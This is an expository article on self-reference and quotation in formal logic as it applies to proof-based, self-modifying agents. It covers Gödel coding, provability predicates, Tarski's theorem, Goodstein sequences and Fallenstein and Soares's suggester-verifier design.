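# Self-reference and quotation in formal theories of an agent's utility and actions

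## Agents that act only on proofs

A proof-based agent is an idealised decision-maker that takes a new action only after it finds a formal proof that the action is at least as good as its default. The agent judges actions by its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. This model lets researchers state precisely the question of what a self-modifying program can prove about its future version before it rewrites itself. To answer that question, the agent needs sentences about its own utility function, possible actions and reasoning. Logic can supply these sentences, but Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and later related results limit what the agent can prove with them.

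The best-known such design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) gave a mathematical model of an agent whose environment runs it and can alter it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, began to publish on the logical side of the problem in 2013. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, in which a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor because it cannot prove its own theory sound. Fallenstein and Soares then combined the two lines of work in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

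### An agent inside its world

Most mathematical models of rational action put the agent outside the world it acts on. The standard example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It considers every computable environment that fits the history so far, gives more weight to the ones with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it, and it never has to reason about itself.

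Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, and he can ignore his own brain because it is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. No clean channel separates her from it, she is too small to hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else. Both she and other things in her world can examine and change her. Orseau and Ring had already pointed out that an agent may tend toward very risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it might alter its memory or hardware.

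Their model reaches Emmy's situation in two steps. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each time step, the agent's current policy (the program and memory that together determine what it does) proposes a next policy, which the environment may install, damage, or replace with something else. Separate channels for actions and observations become redundant, because the environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory. After this step, an outside computer of unlimited power still runs the policy. The second step removes that computer and has the environment run the policy, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides.

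What remains has few parts:

- a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …, one for each time step;
- an environment ρ, which gives the probability ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) that the policy at time t will be πₜ, given all the earlier ones;
- a utility function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each sequence π₁, …, πₜ;
- discount weights γₜ with a finite sum, so that total utility over an endless future stays finite.

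The value V of a history is then the expected discounted utility of everything that follows it:

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)]

For each possible next policy πₜ, the formula adds the utility of reaching it to the value of continuing from it, multiplies the result by the policy's probability, and sums these products. The only thing to choose is π₁, the initial program. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the initial program with the highest value among all programs up to a fixed length, which they interpret as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. This limit applies only to the initial program, and the agent may later grow as far as its world allows.

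Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies by a fixed rule. The agent is a patch of cells, part of which forms a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best π₁ is the starting patch that keeps the heart intact for the greatest expected number of steps. A patch may have to detect and avoid gliders to keep its heart intact for long. The designers use u to evaluate the patch, but the definition doesn't require the patch to contain a description of u, and it can score well without one. A proof-based agent, however, needs a definition of utility to prove that one action has higher utility than another.

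Putting the agent's code inside the environment also means that no agent can be the best in every environment. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, there is an environment where the reward depends on the agent's code, so that this agent gets 0 at every step and every other agent gets 1.

They were also aware of self-reference. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, that calculation is itself one of the events whose consequences it wants to know. Their definition avoids this problem by ranking the candidate programs from outside and selecting the best, which may or may not reason about itself. This defines a best agent but does not help an agent that has to choose from within, and Fallenstein and Soares take up the model at this point. A self-improving system deciding what its next version should be faces the same problem the programmers faced in picking π₁.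 AIXI assumes that its future selves will maximise expected utility, whereas an embedded agent sees its future versions as parts of the environment and has to convince itself that they will behave well. Even if it leaves its code unchanged, the unchanged program is another candidate successor that it needs grounds to trust, so it must reason about programs, including its own.

### Why formal logic

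Fallenstein and Soares assume that their agent does this reasoning in formal logic, which they concede is unrealistic. Proving that a bridge will survive a storm, for example, requires many assumptions about steel and wind. Their model partly accounts for this because the agent can have a probability distribution over environments, but the agent must still prove what follows from that distribution.

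Source code is better suited to proof than weather is, because the rules of a programming language fix what each line does. Fallenstein and Soares think it likely that a self-improving system would use some form of formal logic whenever it wanted very high confidence in a property of its successor's code, though that confidence would depend on the hardware running the code as written. They also expect the difficulties they find in logic to have counterparts in frameworks that don't use proofs. Their evidence is a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead. It has almost the same fault as some proof-based designs, in which the agent can justify putting off an important task forever. One case is weak evidence for a general expectation, but it is somewhat stronger because the designers were trying to avoid this kind of problem.

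Modelling an agent as acting only on proofs leaves out a large part of Emmy's predicament. She has neither the room to model her whole world nor the time to work out everything that follows from what she knows, and Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability among the field's open problems. A purely proof-based agent can't act on uncertain beliefs, so it falls back on its default when it has no proof.

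### Theories, proofs and models

A first-order language is a small artificial language with strict grammar. It has variables (x, y, z), an equals sign, signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). It also has a few symbols for its subject. In the language of arithmetic, ∃z (z + z = x) means that x is even. This formula is neither true nor false by itself, because x is free to stand for any number. A formula with no free variables, such as ∀x ∃z (z + z = x), is a sentence. This one means that every number is even, which is false.

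A theory is a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them, and logicians usually specify it by listing axioms. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A theory T proves φ, written T ⊢ φ, if some proof from the axioms of T ends in φ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses, a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a given list of formulas is a proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, and the search may never end. The agent can therefore let a clever but untrusted component search for proofs and use a simple, trusted one to check them.

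Two theories matter for the agents here. The first, Peano arithmetic (PA), is about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor function s, which takes each number to the next. Its axioms state that different numbers have different successors and that 0 is not a successor, and they give step-by-step rules for addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that these four symbols suffice to define every function that an algorithm can compute. A claim about what a program will output can therefore be written as a sentence about numbers.

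ZFC is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Its only symbol beyond those of logic is ∈, which means "is a member of". Its axioms state that sets with the same members are equal, that an infinite set exists, and that one can build new sets from old ones, for instance by collecting all the subsets of a set or by picking out the members that satisfy a formula. Numbers are also sets, with 0 defined as the empty set ∅, 1 as {∅}, and 2 as {∅, {∅}}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* describes ZFC as the standard foundation for mathematics, in which every mathematical object can be treated as a set. ZFC is attractive for an agent because it can express probabilities, real-valued utilities and infinite discounted sums in one language. It proves everything PA proves about the numbers, and more, including the consistency of PA.

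An interpretation gives a theory's symbols meaning by fixing which objects the variables range over and what each symbol stands for. A model of a theory is an interpretation in which all the theory's axioms are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains that a sentence has a proof from some axioms exactly when it is true in every model of them. Logicians call a sentence of arithmetic simply "true" when it is true in the intended model, the ordinary numbers.

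By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise can neither prove nor disprove some sentence of its language. PA and ZFC therefore each fail to prove some truths about numbers. A cautious agent will miss some actions that are better than the default because it will never prove that they are better.

Errors in the other direction are worse. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent relying on one could justify any action. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. (Textbooks also call rules of proof sound if they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The rules of first-order logic have this property, so a theory with true axioms is sound.) Every sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction cannot be true. But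 a consistent theory can still prove false sentences, which is dangerous for an agent that acts on what it proves.

Suppose a program M searches through all the proofs of PA and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. PA is consistent, so M never stops. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it does not prove that M runs forever. Adding the false sentence "M stops" to PA as an axiom therefore gives a theory that is still consistent, since PA would prove that M never stops if the new axiom led to a contradiction. The theory is unsound, however, because the axiom is false. Suppose an agent that reasons in this theory can take a small payment now or a large one when M stops. It can prove that waiting is better, and it will wait forever. It will never find a contradiction, because however many steps M has run, the theory is consistent with M stopping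 later. The theory's models contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in these models M stops only after one of those extra numbers of steps.

### Two languages

Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from losing track of which language a claim belongs to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* illustrates the distinction with the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" and the English sentence 'The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" means that snow is white.' German is the object language, the one under discussion, and English is the metalanguage, the one in which the discussion takes place. The English sentence is about the German sentence rather than about snow, so it needs quotation marks to name that sentence.

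A proof-based agent writes its proofs in a formal object language, such as the language of set theory. People describe the agent from outside in a metalanguage, which consists of English and ordinary mathematics. A designer who believes the metalanguage statement "ZFC is sound" has a reason to trust an agent that acts on theorems of ZFC. The agent would need the same reason to trust a successor that works the same way, and would have to state it in the object language.

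An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot use all of its designer's vocabulary. Alfred Tarski showed in 1933 that a definition of truth for a language has to be given in an essentially stronger language, so set theory cannot contain a definition of truth for its own sentences (*Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The agent therefore has no formula that means "is a true sentence of set theory", but it can have one that means "is provable in ZFC". Checking a proof is a mechanical operation on strings of symbols, and once each string is coded as a number or a set, set theory can describe that operation like any other computation.

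## Quotation and numerals in the language of set theory

The language of set theory has variables, logical symbols and ∈, but no symbol for the number 2, the empty set or the sentence "0 = 1". An agent that reasons in ZFC still has to make statements about particular numbers, formulas and proofs. It can do so because each of these objects is a set or is coded by one, and a formula can describe that set.

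### Numbers without number symbols

Each number is the set of all smaller numbers, which is why 0, 1 and 2 are ∅, {∅} and {∅, {∅}}. The successor of x therefore contains everything in x, and also x itself. Membership is enough to express both ideas (↔ means "if and only if"):

- "x is 0" becomes ∀u ¬(u ∈ x);
- "y is the successor of x" becomes ∀u (u ∈ y ↔ (u ∈ x ∨ u = x)).

Because each number contains all the smaller ones, "x > y" is just y ∈ x.

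Mathematicians still write 0 and S(x), where S stands for "successor of", but in set theory these are shorthand. To eliminate S(x) from a formula, one replaces it with a new variable and adds the condition that this variable is the successor of x, so "S(x) has the property φ" becomes "there is a y such that y is the successor of x and φ(y)". This works because ZFC proves that every set has exactly one successor.

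The numeral n̄ is 0 with n copies of S in front of it. The number n is an object, and n̄ is an expression that names it. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the overbar with two metalanguage variables, m = 2 and n = 1. The quotation ⌜m̄ > n̄⌝ then refers to the formula S(S(0)) > S(0), in which the letters m and n do not occur. Without the overbars, ⌜m > n⌝ would refer to a formula with two free variables, which is neither true nor false. Eliminating 0, S and > from the example leaves a formula with membership and equality alone:

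∃x ∃y ∃z [∀u ¬(u ∈ x) ∧ ∀u (u ∈ y ↔ (u ∈ x ∨ u = x)) ∧ ∀u (u ∈ z ↔ (u ∈ y ∨ u = y)) ∧ y ∈ z]

The three descriptions define x, y and z as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the last clause is the comparison. ZFC proves the sentence in a few lines. Its axioms imply that the three sets exist, and substituting y for u in the description of z gives y ∈ z.

Such descriptions grow by one clause for each successor. Numerals written out in braces grow much faster, and the one for 10 already contains the sign ∅ 512 times.

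### Formulas as sets

Gödel coded formulas as numbers. Following a later treatment by Stanisław Świerczkowski, *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2014) instead codes them as hereditarily finite sets. These are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to ∅. The main tool is the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩, defined as {{x}, {x, y}} because {x, y} doesn't record which element comes first.

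Paulson codes the variable xᵢ as the number i, and the formula x₁ = x₂ as a triple made of a code for "=" and the codes of the two variables. A scheme of the same kind might use 0, 1 and 2 as the codes of the signs ∈, ¬ and ∀. The formula ∀x₁ ¬(x₁ ∈ x₂), which means that x₂ is empty, then gets its code in four steps:

1. The variables x₁ and x₂ become the numbers 1 and 2.
2. x₁ ∈ x₂ becomes a = ⟨0, ⟨1, 2⟩⟩, which is the set {{0}, {0, {{1}, {1, 2}}}}.
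3. ¬(x₁ ∈ x₂) becomes b = ⟨1, a⟩.
4. ∀x₁ ¬(x₁ ∈ x₂) becomes ⟨2, ⟨1, b⟩⟩.

We can read the formula back from the set. The outermost pair begins with 2, so the formula begins with ∀. The next entry codes the variable, and the rest codes what follows it. The number 1 codes both ¬ and x₁, but its position always shows which one it stands for.

The same steps work in arithmetic if ⟨x, y⟩ is the number 2ˣ · 3ʸ. The pair ⟨1, 2⟩ is then 18, and a is 3¹⁸, or 387,420,489. The code b of the negation is 2 · 3^387,420,489, which has about 185 million digits. Nobody has to write such numbers down, so their size is not a problem in principle. It is a greater nuisance that PA has no symbol for powers, so the coding requires first developing a fair amount of number theory in PA. With sets, Paulson could skip this and did not even need multiplication. The choice is one of convenience, because PA and the theory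 of hereditarily finite sets can each be interpreted in the other and so have the same strength, as he notes in the companion paper, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021). ZFC has all these finite sets and infinite ones as well.

The corner quotes ⌜φ⌝ denote the code of φ. Strictly, a code is an object and cannot occur in a formula, so inside a formula ⌜φ⌝ abbreviates an expression that names the code. Such an expression always exists, since every code is built from ∅ in finitely many steps. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* marks this distinction by using #[A] for the code and ⌜A⌝ for its numeral, while Fallenstein and Soares put corner quotes around every formula they mention.

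### The proof relation and the provability predicate

A proof is a finite list of formulas, so a finite sequence of codes can represent it, and this sequence is one more hereditarily finite set. The proof relation Prf_T(y, x) is a formula meaning "y is a proof in T of the formula with code x". Written out, it has three parts:

- y is a finite sequence of codes y₁, …, yₖ;
- the last of them, yₖ, is x;
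- each yᵢ either is the code of an axiom of T or follows by a rule from earlier entries. For the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, this means that some earlier entry is the code of an implication from another earlier entry to yᵢ.

A separate formula must express "x is the code of an axiom of T." ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but they follow finitely many patterns, and a formula can describe each pattern.

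The provability predicate □_T⌜φ⌝ is then the sentence ∃y Prf_T(y, ⌜φ⌝), which means that some proof of φ from the axioms of T exists.

Whether a given list is a proof of φ can be checked in finitely many steps, and T can settle every such case. If the object with code n is a proof of φ, then T proves Prf_T(n̄, ⌜φ⌝), and if it isn't, T proves the negation. With the added quantifier in □_T, only the first half is guaranteed. When T proves φ, it also proves □_T⌜φ⌝, because it can verify the actual proof. When T does not prove φ, no finite check shows that every list fails, and T may be unable to prove ¬□_T⌜φ⌝. For example, the program M searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and stops if it finds one. The sentence □_PA⌜0 = 1⌝, which is true exactly if M stops, is false, but PA cannot refute it.

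Most textbooks don't fully write out the formulas behind Prf_T. Paulson wrote them all out for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. He had to define every predicate twice, once in the proof assistant's logic, for reasoning about the theory from outside, and once as a formula of the theory itself. He needed about 600 lines of explicit steps to prove, within the theory, that substituting into a formula gives a unique result.

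### Variables inside quotation marks

An agent with several possible actions needs general statements about what is provable of each, such as "for every n, T proves φ of n". The formula ∀n □_T⌜φ(n)⌝ does not express this, because ⌜φ(n)⌝ is one fixed set containing a code for the letter n, and the outer quantifier does not bind that coded letter. Similarly, "for every city x, the word 'x' has one letter" is a statement about the letter x, not about Paris or Rome.

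The remedy is to compute a different code for each n. This takes two functions on codes. One of them, num, takes a number to the code of its numeral:

- num(0) = ⌜0⌝;
- num(n + 1) = ⟨⌜S⌝, num(n)⟩.

The other, sub, takes ⌜φ⌝ and n, and replaces the free variable of φ with num(n) wherever it occurs. If φ(x) is "x is even", then sub(⌜φ⌝, 2) is the code of "S(S(0)) is even". The expression □_T⌜φ(n̄)⌝ abbreviates ∃y Prf_T(y, sub(⌜φ⌝, n)). In this longer form, n is an ordinary free variable, so a quantifier can bind it. In pure set theory, where S is shorthand, num(n) is the code of a description such as "the successor of the empty set", and sub inserts that description.

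Functions like sub are also shorthand, and eliminating them takes care. Paulson found that two standard accounts are misleading here, because they put the statement "x′ is the name of x" inside the coded formula, where later substitutions may change it. His version introduces a new variable x′ for the name and keeps the statement that x′ names x outside the quotation.

Fallenstein and Soares use both kinds of occurrence in one formula, ∀n ∈ ℕ: □_T⌜φ(n̄)⌝ → φ(n), where ℕ is the set of natural numbers. The left side of the implication is about a sentence that contains the numeral of n, while the right side is about n itself. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible observations and actions and treat these as numbers, so each action a has a numeral ā and □_T⌜φ(ā)⌝ makes sense. For example, if 1 stands for pressing a button and 0 for leaving it alone, the numerals are S(0) and 0.

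The overbar always gives the standard numeral, but other names for the same number can behave differently. Let c be the number that is 1 if M stops and 0 if it does not. M never stops, so c is 0. PA proves 0 = 0 but not c = 0, because proving c = 0 would amount to proving that M runs forever. Whether a sentence is provable thus depends on how it names the objects it is about. Each number has only one standard numeral, a row of S's before 0, but a finite set can have several names. For example, {0, 1} can be built by adding 0 first or 1 first. Świerczkowski dealt with this by putting all the hereditarily finite sets in a fixed order. Paulson avoided the ordering by proving what he needed for any name of the set, however built.

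The method does not work for all real numbers. A function that gave every real number r a name r̄ would have to give different numbers different names. Names are finite strings of symbols, and all such strings can be arranged in a single list. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers, so there is no such function, and sub cannot give a meaning to "for every real number r, T proves φ(r̄)". The quantifier can still go inside the quotation, as in □_T⌜for every real number r, φ(r)⌝. Fractions have standard names, made from the numerals of the numerator and denominator. A particular real number with a definition, such as √2, can appear in a quotation under that definition, though the example of c shows that a definition does not always let T prove the number's value. Expected utilities are real numbers, so this limit applies to an agent that quotes statements about them.

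### Proving each case and proving the general claim

If A is a finite set of actions and T proves φ(ā) for each action a in A, then T also proves "φ holds for every action in A", because it can join the separate proofs into one proof by cases. With infinitely many cases there is nothing to join, since a proof has to be finite. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

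- PA proves φ(n̄) for each number n;
- PA proves ∀n □_PA⌜φ(n̄)⌝, the statement that each case is provable;
- PA proves ∀n φ(n), the general claim itself.

Each claim follows from the one below it, though deriving the first from the second requires assuming that PA proves a proof exists only when one does. Neither implication can be reversed, and Goodstein sequences show that the third claim does not follow from the second.

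A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and their exponents in turn, written the same way until no number greater than 2 appears. Changing every base 2 to 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in the same way in base 3, then every base 3 becomes a 4 and 1 is subtracted, and so on. Starting from 3 = 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2 · 3² + 2 · 3 + 2. The next terms are 41, 60 and 83, and the terms keep growing for an extremely long time, but this sequence also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 100 million digits.

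Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, retells the proof, which uses ordinals. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, starting with ω, the first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and no sequence of ordinals can go down forever. Replace the base in each term by ω. The sequence from 4 then turns into

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, ω²·2 + ω + 5, …

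Because ω has replaced the base, changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore go down at every step while the numbers go up. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, so the sequence of numbers must end. All the ordinals in the argument lie below ε₀, the first ordinal β for which ω^β = β.

Let G(n) mean that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0. For each particular n, the proof needs only the ordinals up to some fixed point below ε₀, and Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can justify the argument up to any such point. PA therefore proves G(n̄) for each n. Gadsby explains in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) that one can carry out Gentzen's construction inside PA, so PA also proves ∀n □_PA⌜G(n̄)⌝. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove ∀n G(n). E. A. Cichon later gave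 a shorter proof based on how fast the lengths of the sequences grow. PA can prove that a computation always ends only if its running time stays below certain bounds, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually exceed all of them.

Goodstein claimed in the draft of his paper that his theorem was unprovable in number theory. Paul Bernays, who refereed the paper, objected in a 1942 letter that the theorem could not even be stated there, since it covered sequences in which the base grows in any way at all, and PA has no variables for arbitrary functions. Goodstein removed the claim. Rathjen points out that Goodstein could have restricted the theorem to sequences with a simple computable rule, which PA can express. He would then have had an unprovable statement some thirty years before logicians celebrated the first mathematical examples.

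Goodstein sequences also give a concrete case where PA fails to prove that its own theorems are true. PA proves ∀n □_PA⌜G(n̄)⌝ but not ∀n G(n), so it cannot prove ∀n (□_PA⌜G(n̄)⌝ → G(n)), which would let it derive the second from the first. An agent that reasons in PA may therefore know that every case has a proof and still be unable to assert the general claim.

A different formula separates the first two claims. Let φ(n) mean that n is not the code of a PA proof of "M stops". PA has no proof of that false sentence, so φ(n̄) is true for each n, and PA proves each case by checking n. Suppose PA also proved that every case is provable. Then PA would prove the following: if some n coded a proof of "M stops", PA would prove that it did and would also prove φ(n̄), so PA would be inconsistent and M would stop. PA would thus prove "if PA proves that M stops, then M stops". By Löb's theorem, PA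 would then prove "M stops", but it has no such proof.

The same contrast appears in an agent's trust in proofs. For each particular n, T proves "if n̄ is a proof of φ, then φ". If n is a proof of φ, T proves φ outright, and if it isn't, T refutes the "if" part. Gadsby credits Gödel with first noticing this. T usually cannot prove the general statement "if some n is a proof of φ, then φ", which is □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ. An agent can therefore trust a proof it has in front of it, but has difficulty trusting proofs that nobody has found yet, such as those on which a successor will act.

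### Why quotation does not provide a truth predicate

Codes let us state Tarski's theorem precisely. A truth predicate for T is a formula True(x) such that T proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ in the language of T. No consistent theory T with enough arithmetic for coding has such a formula.

The proof is short. By the diagonal lemma, a general method for building self-referring sentences, there is a sentence L for which T proves

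L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

L amounts to "this sentence is not true". If True were a truth predicate, T would also prove

True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.

Together these give L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction, so T would be inconsistent.

This argument does not rule out a provability predicate. Replacing True with □_T gives a sentence L satisfying L ↔ ¬□_T⌜L⌝, but T does not prove □_T⌜L⌝ ↔ L, so no contradiction follows. The argument shows only that a consistent T cannot prove L.

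Without a truth predicate, the agent can still assert any single sentence φ directly, but it cannot express "every theorem of T is true" in one sentence, because that claim covers infinitely many sentences. It can only consider the instances □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ one by one, so soundness takes the form of a schema.

### Truth predicates for part of the language

The natural numbers form a set, so ZFC can define truth for all sentences of arithmetic and prove a single sentence stating that every theorem of PA is true. A theory can also define truth for formulas of its own language up to a fixed complexity.

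Logicians measure this by counting quantifiers. A bounded quantifier, such as "for every x below 100", needs only a finite check. A Σₙ formula begins with at most n alternating groups of unbounded quantifiers, starting with ∃, and everything after them is bounded. For each n there is a formula Trₙ that works as a truth predicate for Σₙ formulas. The construction goes up level by level:

- For formulas with only bounded quantifiers, truth is the outcome of a computation, and Tr₀ describes that computation.
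- A Σₙ₊₁ formula has the form ∃x ψ(x), where the negation of ψ is equivalent to a Σₙ formula. It is true if there is a number k for which Trₙ does not hold of ⌜¬ψ(k̄)⌝.

Tarski's argument does not rule out Trₙ. The sentence L for Trₙ would be equivalent to ¬Trₙ(⌜L⌝), and the negation turns the opening ∃ into ∀, so L falls outside the class of formulas that Trₙ covers. ZFC has similar predicates for its own language, with a second argument y that lists the values of the free variables, as in Trₙ(⌜φ⌝, y). These values can be any sets, including real numbers that have no name and so cannot be mentioned in a quoted sentence.

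With Trₙ, an agent can express a limited form of trust in one sentence, which Gadsby writes as "every Σₙ sentence that T proves satisfies Trₙ". T can't necessarily prove this sentence, but PA can prove sentences of this kind about weaker theories. If W consists of finitely many axioms of PA, then PA can prove that any proof from W converts into one whose formulas are no more complicated than the axioms of W and the conclusion. A single Trₙ then covers all these proofs. PA proves that the axioms satisfy Trₙ and that the rules preserve it, so it proves that every theorem of W of a given form is true. This lets Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, state exactly when "each case is provable" yields the general claim, a result he credits to Gadsby. If PA proves that all the cases have proofs from one fixed finite set of its axioms, then PA proves ∀n φ(n). The proofs for Goodstein sequences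 need more and more of PA's axioms as n grows, so the step fails for them.

Artemov uses partial truth predicates to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. Any proof D in PA is finite, so some n bounds the complexity of its formulas. Every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ, every rule preserves it, and 0 = 1 does not satisfy it, so D is not a proof of 0 = 1. PA can carry out this argument for each D and can also prove that the method works for every D. Artemov counts this as a proof of consistency because he takes consistency to be the series of claims "0 is not a proof of a contradiction", "1 is not a proof of a contradiction" and so on. Gödel's theorem is about the stronger sentence ∀n ¬Prf_PA(n, ⌜0 = 1⌝), which in nonstandard models of PA also covers extra "numbers", none of which is the code of a real proof. He adds that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify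 themselves.

Gadsby takes no side on what consistency means, but one of his results shows how little the proof requires. When φ is mechanically checkable, PA proves ∀n □_PA⌜φ(n̄)⌝ if and only if it proves "if PA is consistent, then ∀n φ(n)". When ∀n φ(n) states that PA is consistent, the second statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which any theory proves. A trivial method even produces a proof of each instance by checking whether n is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the check is written out as a proof, and if it is, the contradiction is used to prove whatever is required. Artemov knows of this method and excludes it by requiring a genuine informal argument behind the formal one, as there is in his own proof.

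A proof-based agent gains nothing from the choice between these readings of "consistency". Artemov himself shows that proofs of this kind add no new theorems to PA, so an agent that acts only on theorems can justify exactly the same actions as before. It still cannot prove the general statement it would need to trust proofs it has not yet seen.

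## Stating the agent's utility function and its proposed action

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent acts only on theorems, and the theorem it looks for compares a proposed action with the default. This theorem names the proposed action with a numeral but refers to the action's utility only through a definition, so how the designers word that definition can change what the agent does.

### One observation, one action

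Fallenstein and Soares shorten Orseau and Ring's endless sequence of policies to a single step. The agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and takes one action a from a finite set A. A policy is a function from O to A, which can be written as a table listing one action for each possible observation. With two observations and three actions, there are nine policies.

An action specifies both the agent's external output, such as a command to a robot's arm, and its internal state after the choice, including the program it will run next. Rewriting its own code is therefore an action like any other, and so is leaving the code unchanged.

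The function EU takes an observation and an action and gives a number between 0 and 1, the expected utility of taking that action after that observation. It contains nearly everything the agent believes about the world, including what its later versions will do. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, spells it out as

EU(o, a) = E[U | O = o, do(A := a)].

Here U is the utility of the outcome and E is the expected value. The notation do(A := a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a, which differs from learning that the agent chose a.

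The agent has only a definition of EU and never has to calculate its value. The definition is a formula of set theory that holds of o, a and r exactly when r is the expected utility of a after o. It may contain infinite sums or refer to facts that no algorithm can determine, but a proof can still compare two actions without calculating the expected utility of either. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of a program that could double the speed of one of its subroutines and would need negligible time to make the change. It may be easy to prove that the change is worth making, whatever the exact utilities are.

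### The target theorem

Let π_fb be the fallback policy. Before taking action a after observation o, the agent needs a proof of the target theorem

EU(ō, ā) ≥ EU(ō, π_fb(ō)).

The overbars mark ō and ā as numerals, which programmers would call literals. There are finitely many target theorems, one for each pair of an observation and an action.

EU is shorthand for its definition. Written out in full, the target theorem is that there are real numbers r and r′ such that r fits the definition for the proposed action, r′ fits it for the fallback action, and r ≥ r′. The theorem describes these numbers without naming them, so it doesn't matter that most real numbers have no names.

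The symbol π_fb also stands for a definition, but one that describes a program the agent can run. If the program outputs action b on observation o, then T can prove π_fb(ō) = b̄ from the steps of the computation, so replacing π_fb(ō) with the numeral b̄ does not change what T can prove. EU need not be computable, so in general we cannot calculate a number to replace EU(ō, ā).

The same distinction appears in recent work on agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write the expected utility of an action as the expected utility given "I do a", with the actual value of a inserted. They mark the inserted value with corner quotes instead of an overbar, and compare the insertion to a Python f-string, in which {username} becomes "Alice" before anyone reads the text. Their agents can also think of an action as "whatever my decision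 rule selects", without knowing which action that is.

### An untrusted suggester and a simple verifier

Fallenstein and Soares divide the agent into an intelligent component that nobody has to trust and a simple one that has to be correct. The suggester σ is a program that takes the observation and returns either an error value or an action with a proof. On observation o, the agent proceeds as follows:

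1. It runs σ on o.
2. If σ returns an error, the agent takes the fallback action π_fb(o).
3. If σ returns an action a and a proof, the verifier checks that it is a valid proof in T of the target theorem for o and a.
4. If the proof passes, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes π_fb(o).

They write the resulting policy as sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb). The suggester σ and the fallback policy π_fb have to be programs that run, whereas EU is only a definition. Soares marks this difference by putting the utility function in corner quotes, as in sv_T(⌜U⌝, σ, π_fb).

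This agent does at least as well as its fallback if the theorems of T are true. If it takes the fallback action, the two expected utilities are equal. If it takes another action a, the verifier has accepted a proof in T of EU(ō, ā) ≥ EU(ō, π_fb(ō)), and since the theorems of T are true, a is at least as good as the fallback action.

This argument holds regardless of how the suggester works or what it is trying to do. A hostile suggester can choose among the actions that have valid proofs, and it can withhold a proof of the best one, but it cannot lower the expected utility below that of the fallback. The argument does assume that T is right about the target theorems, an assumption the designers can assert when reasoning in the metalanguage.

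The guarantee also depends on how EU is defined. If the definition leaves out something the designers care about, a valid proof can lead to an action they would regret. Even with a good definition, an action with higher expected utility may, through bad luck, turn out worse than the fallback.

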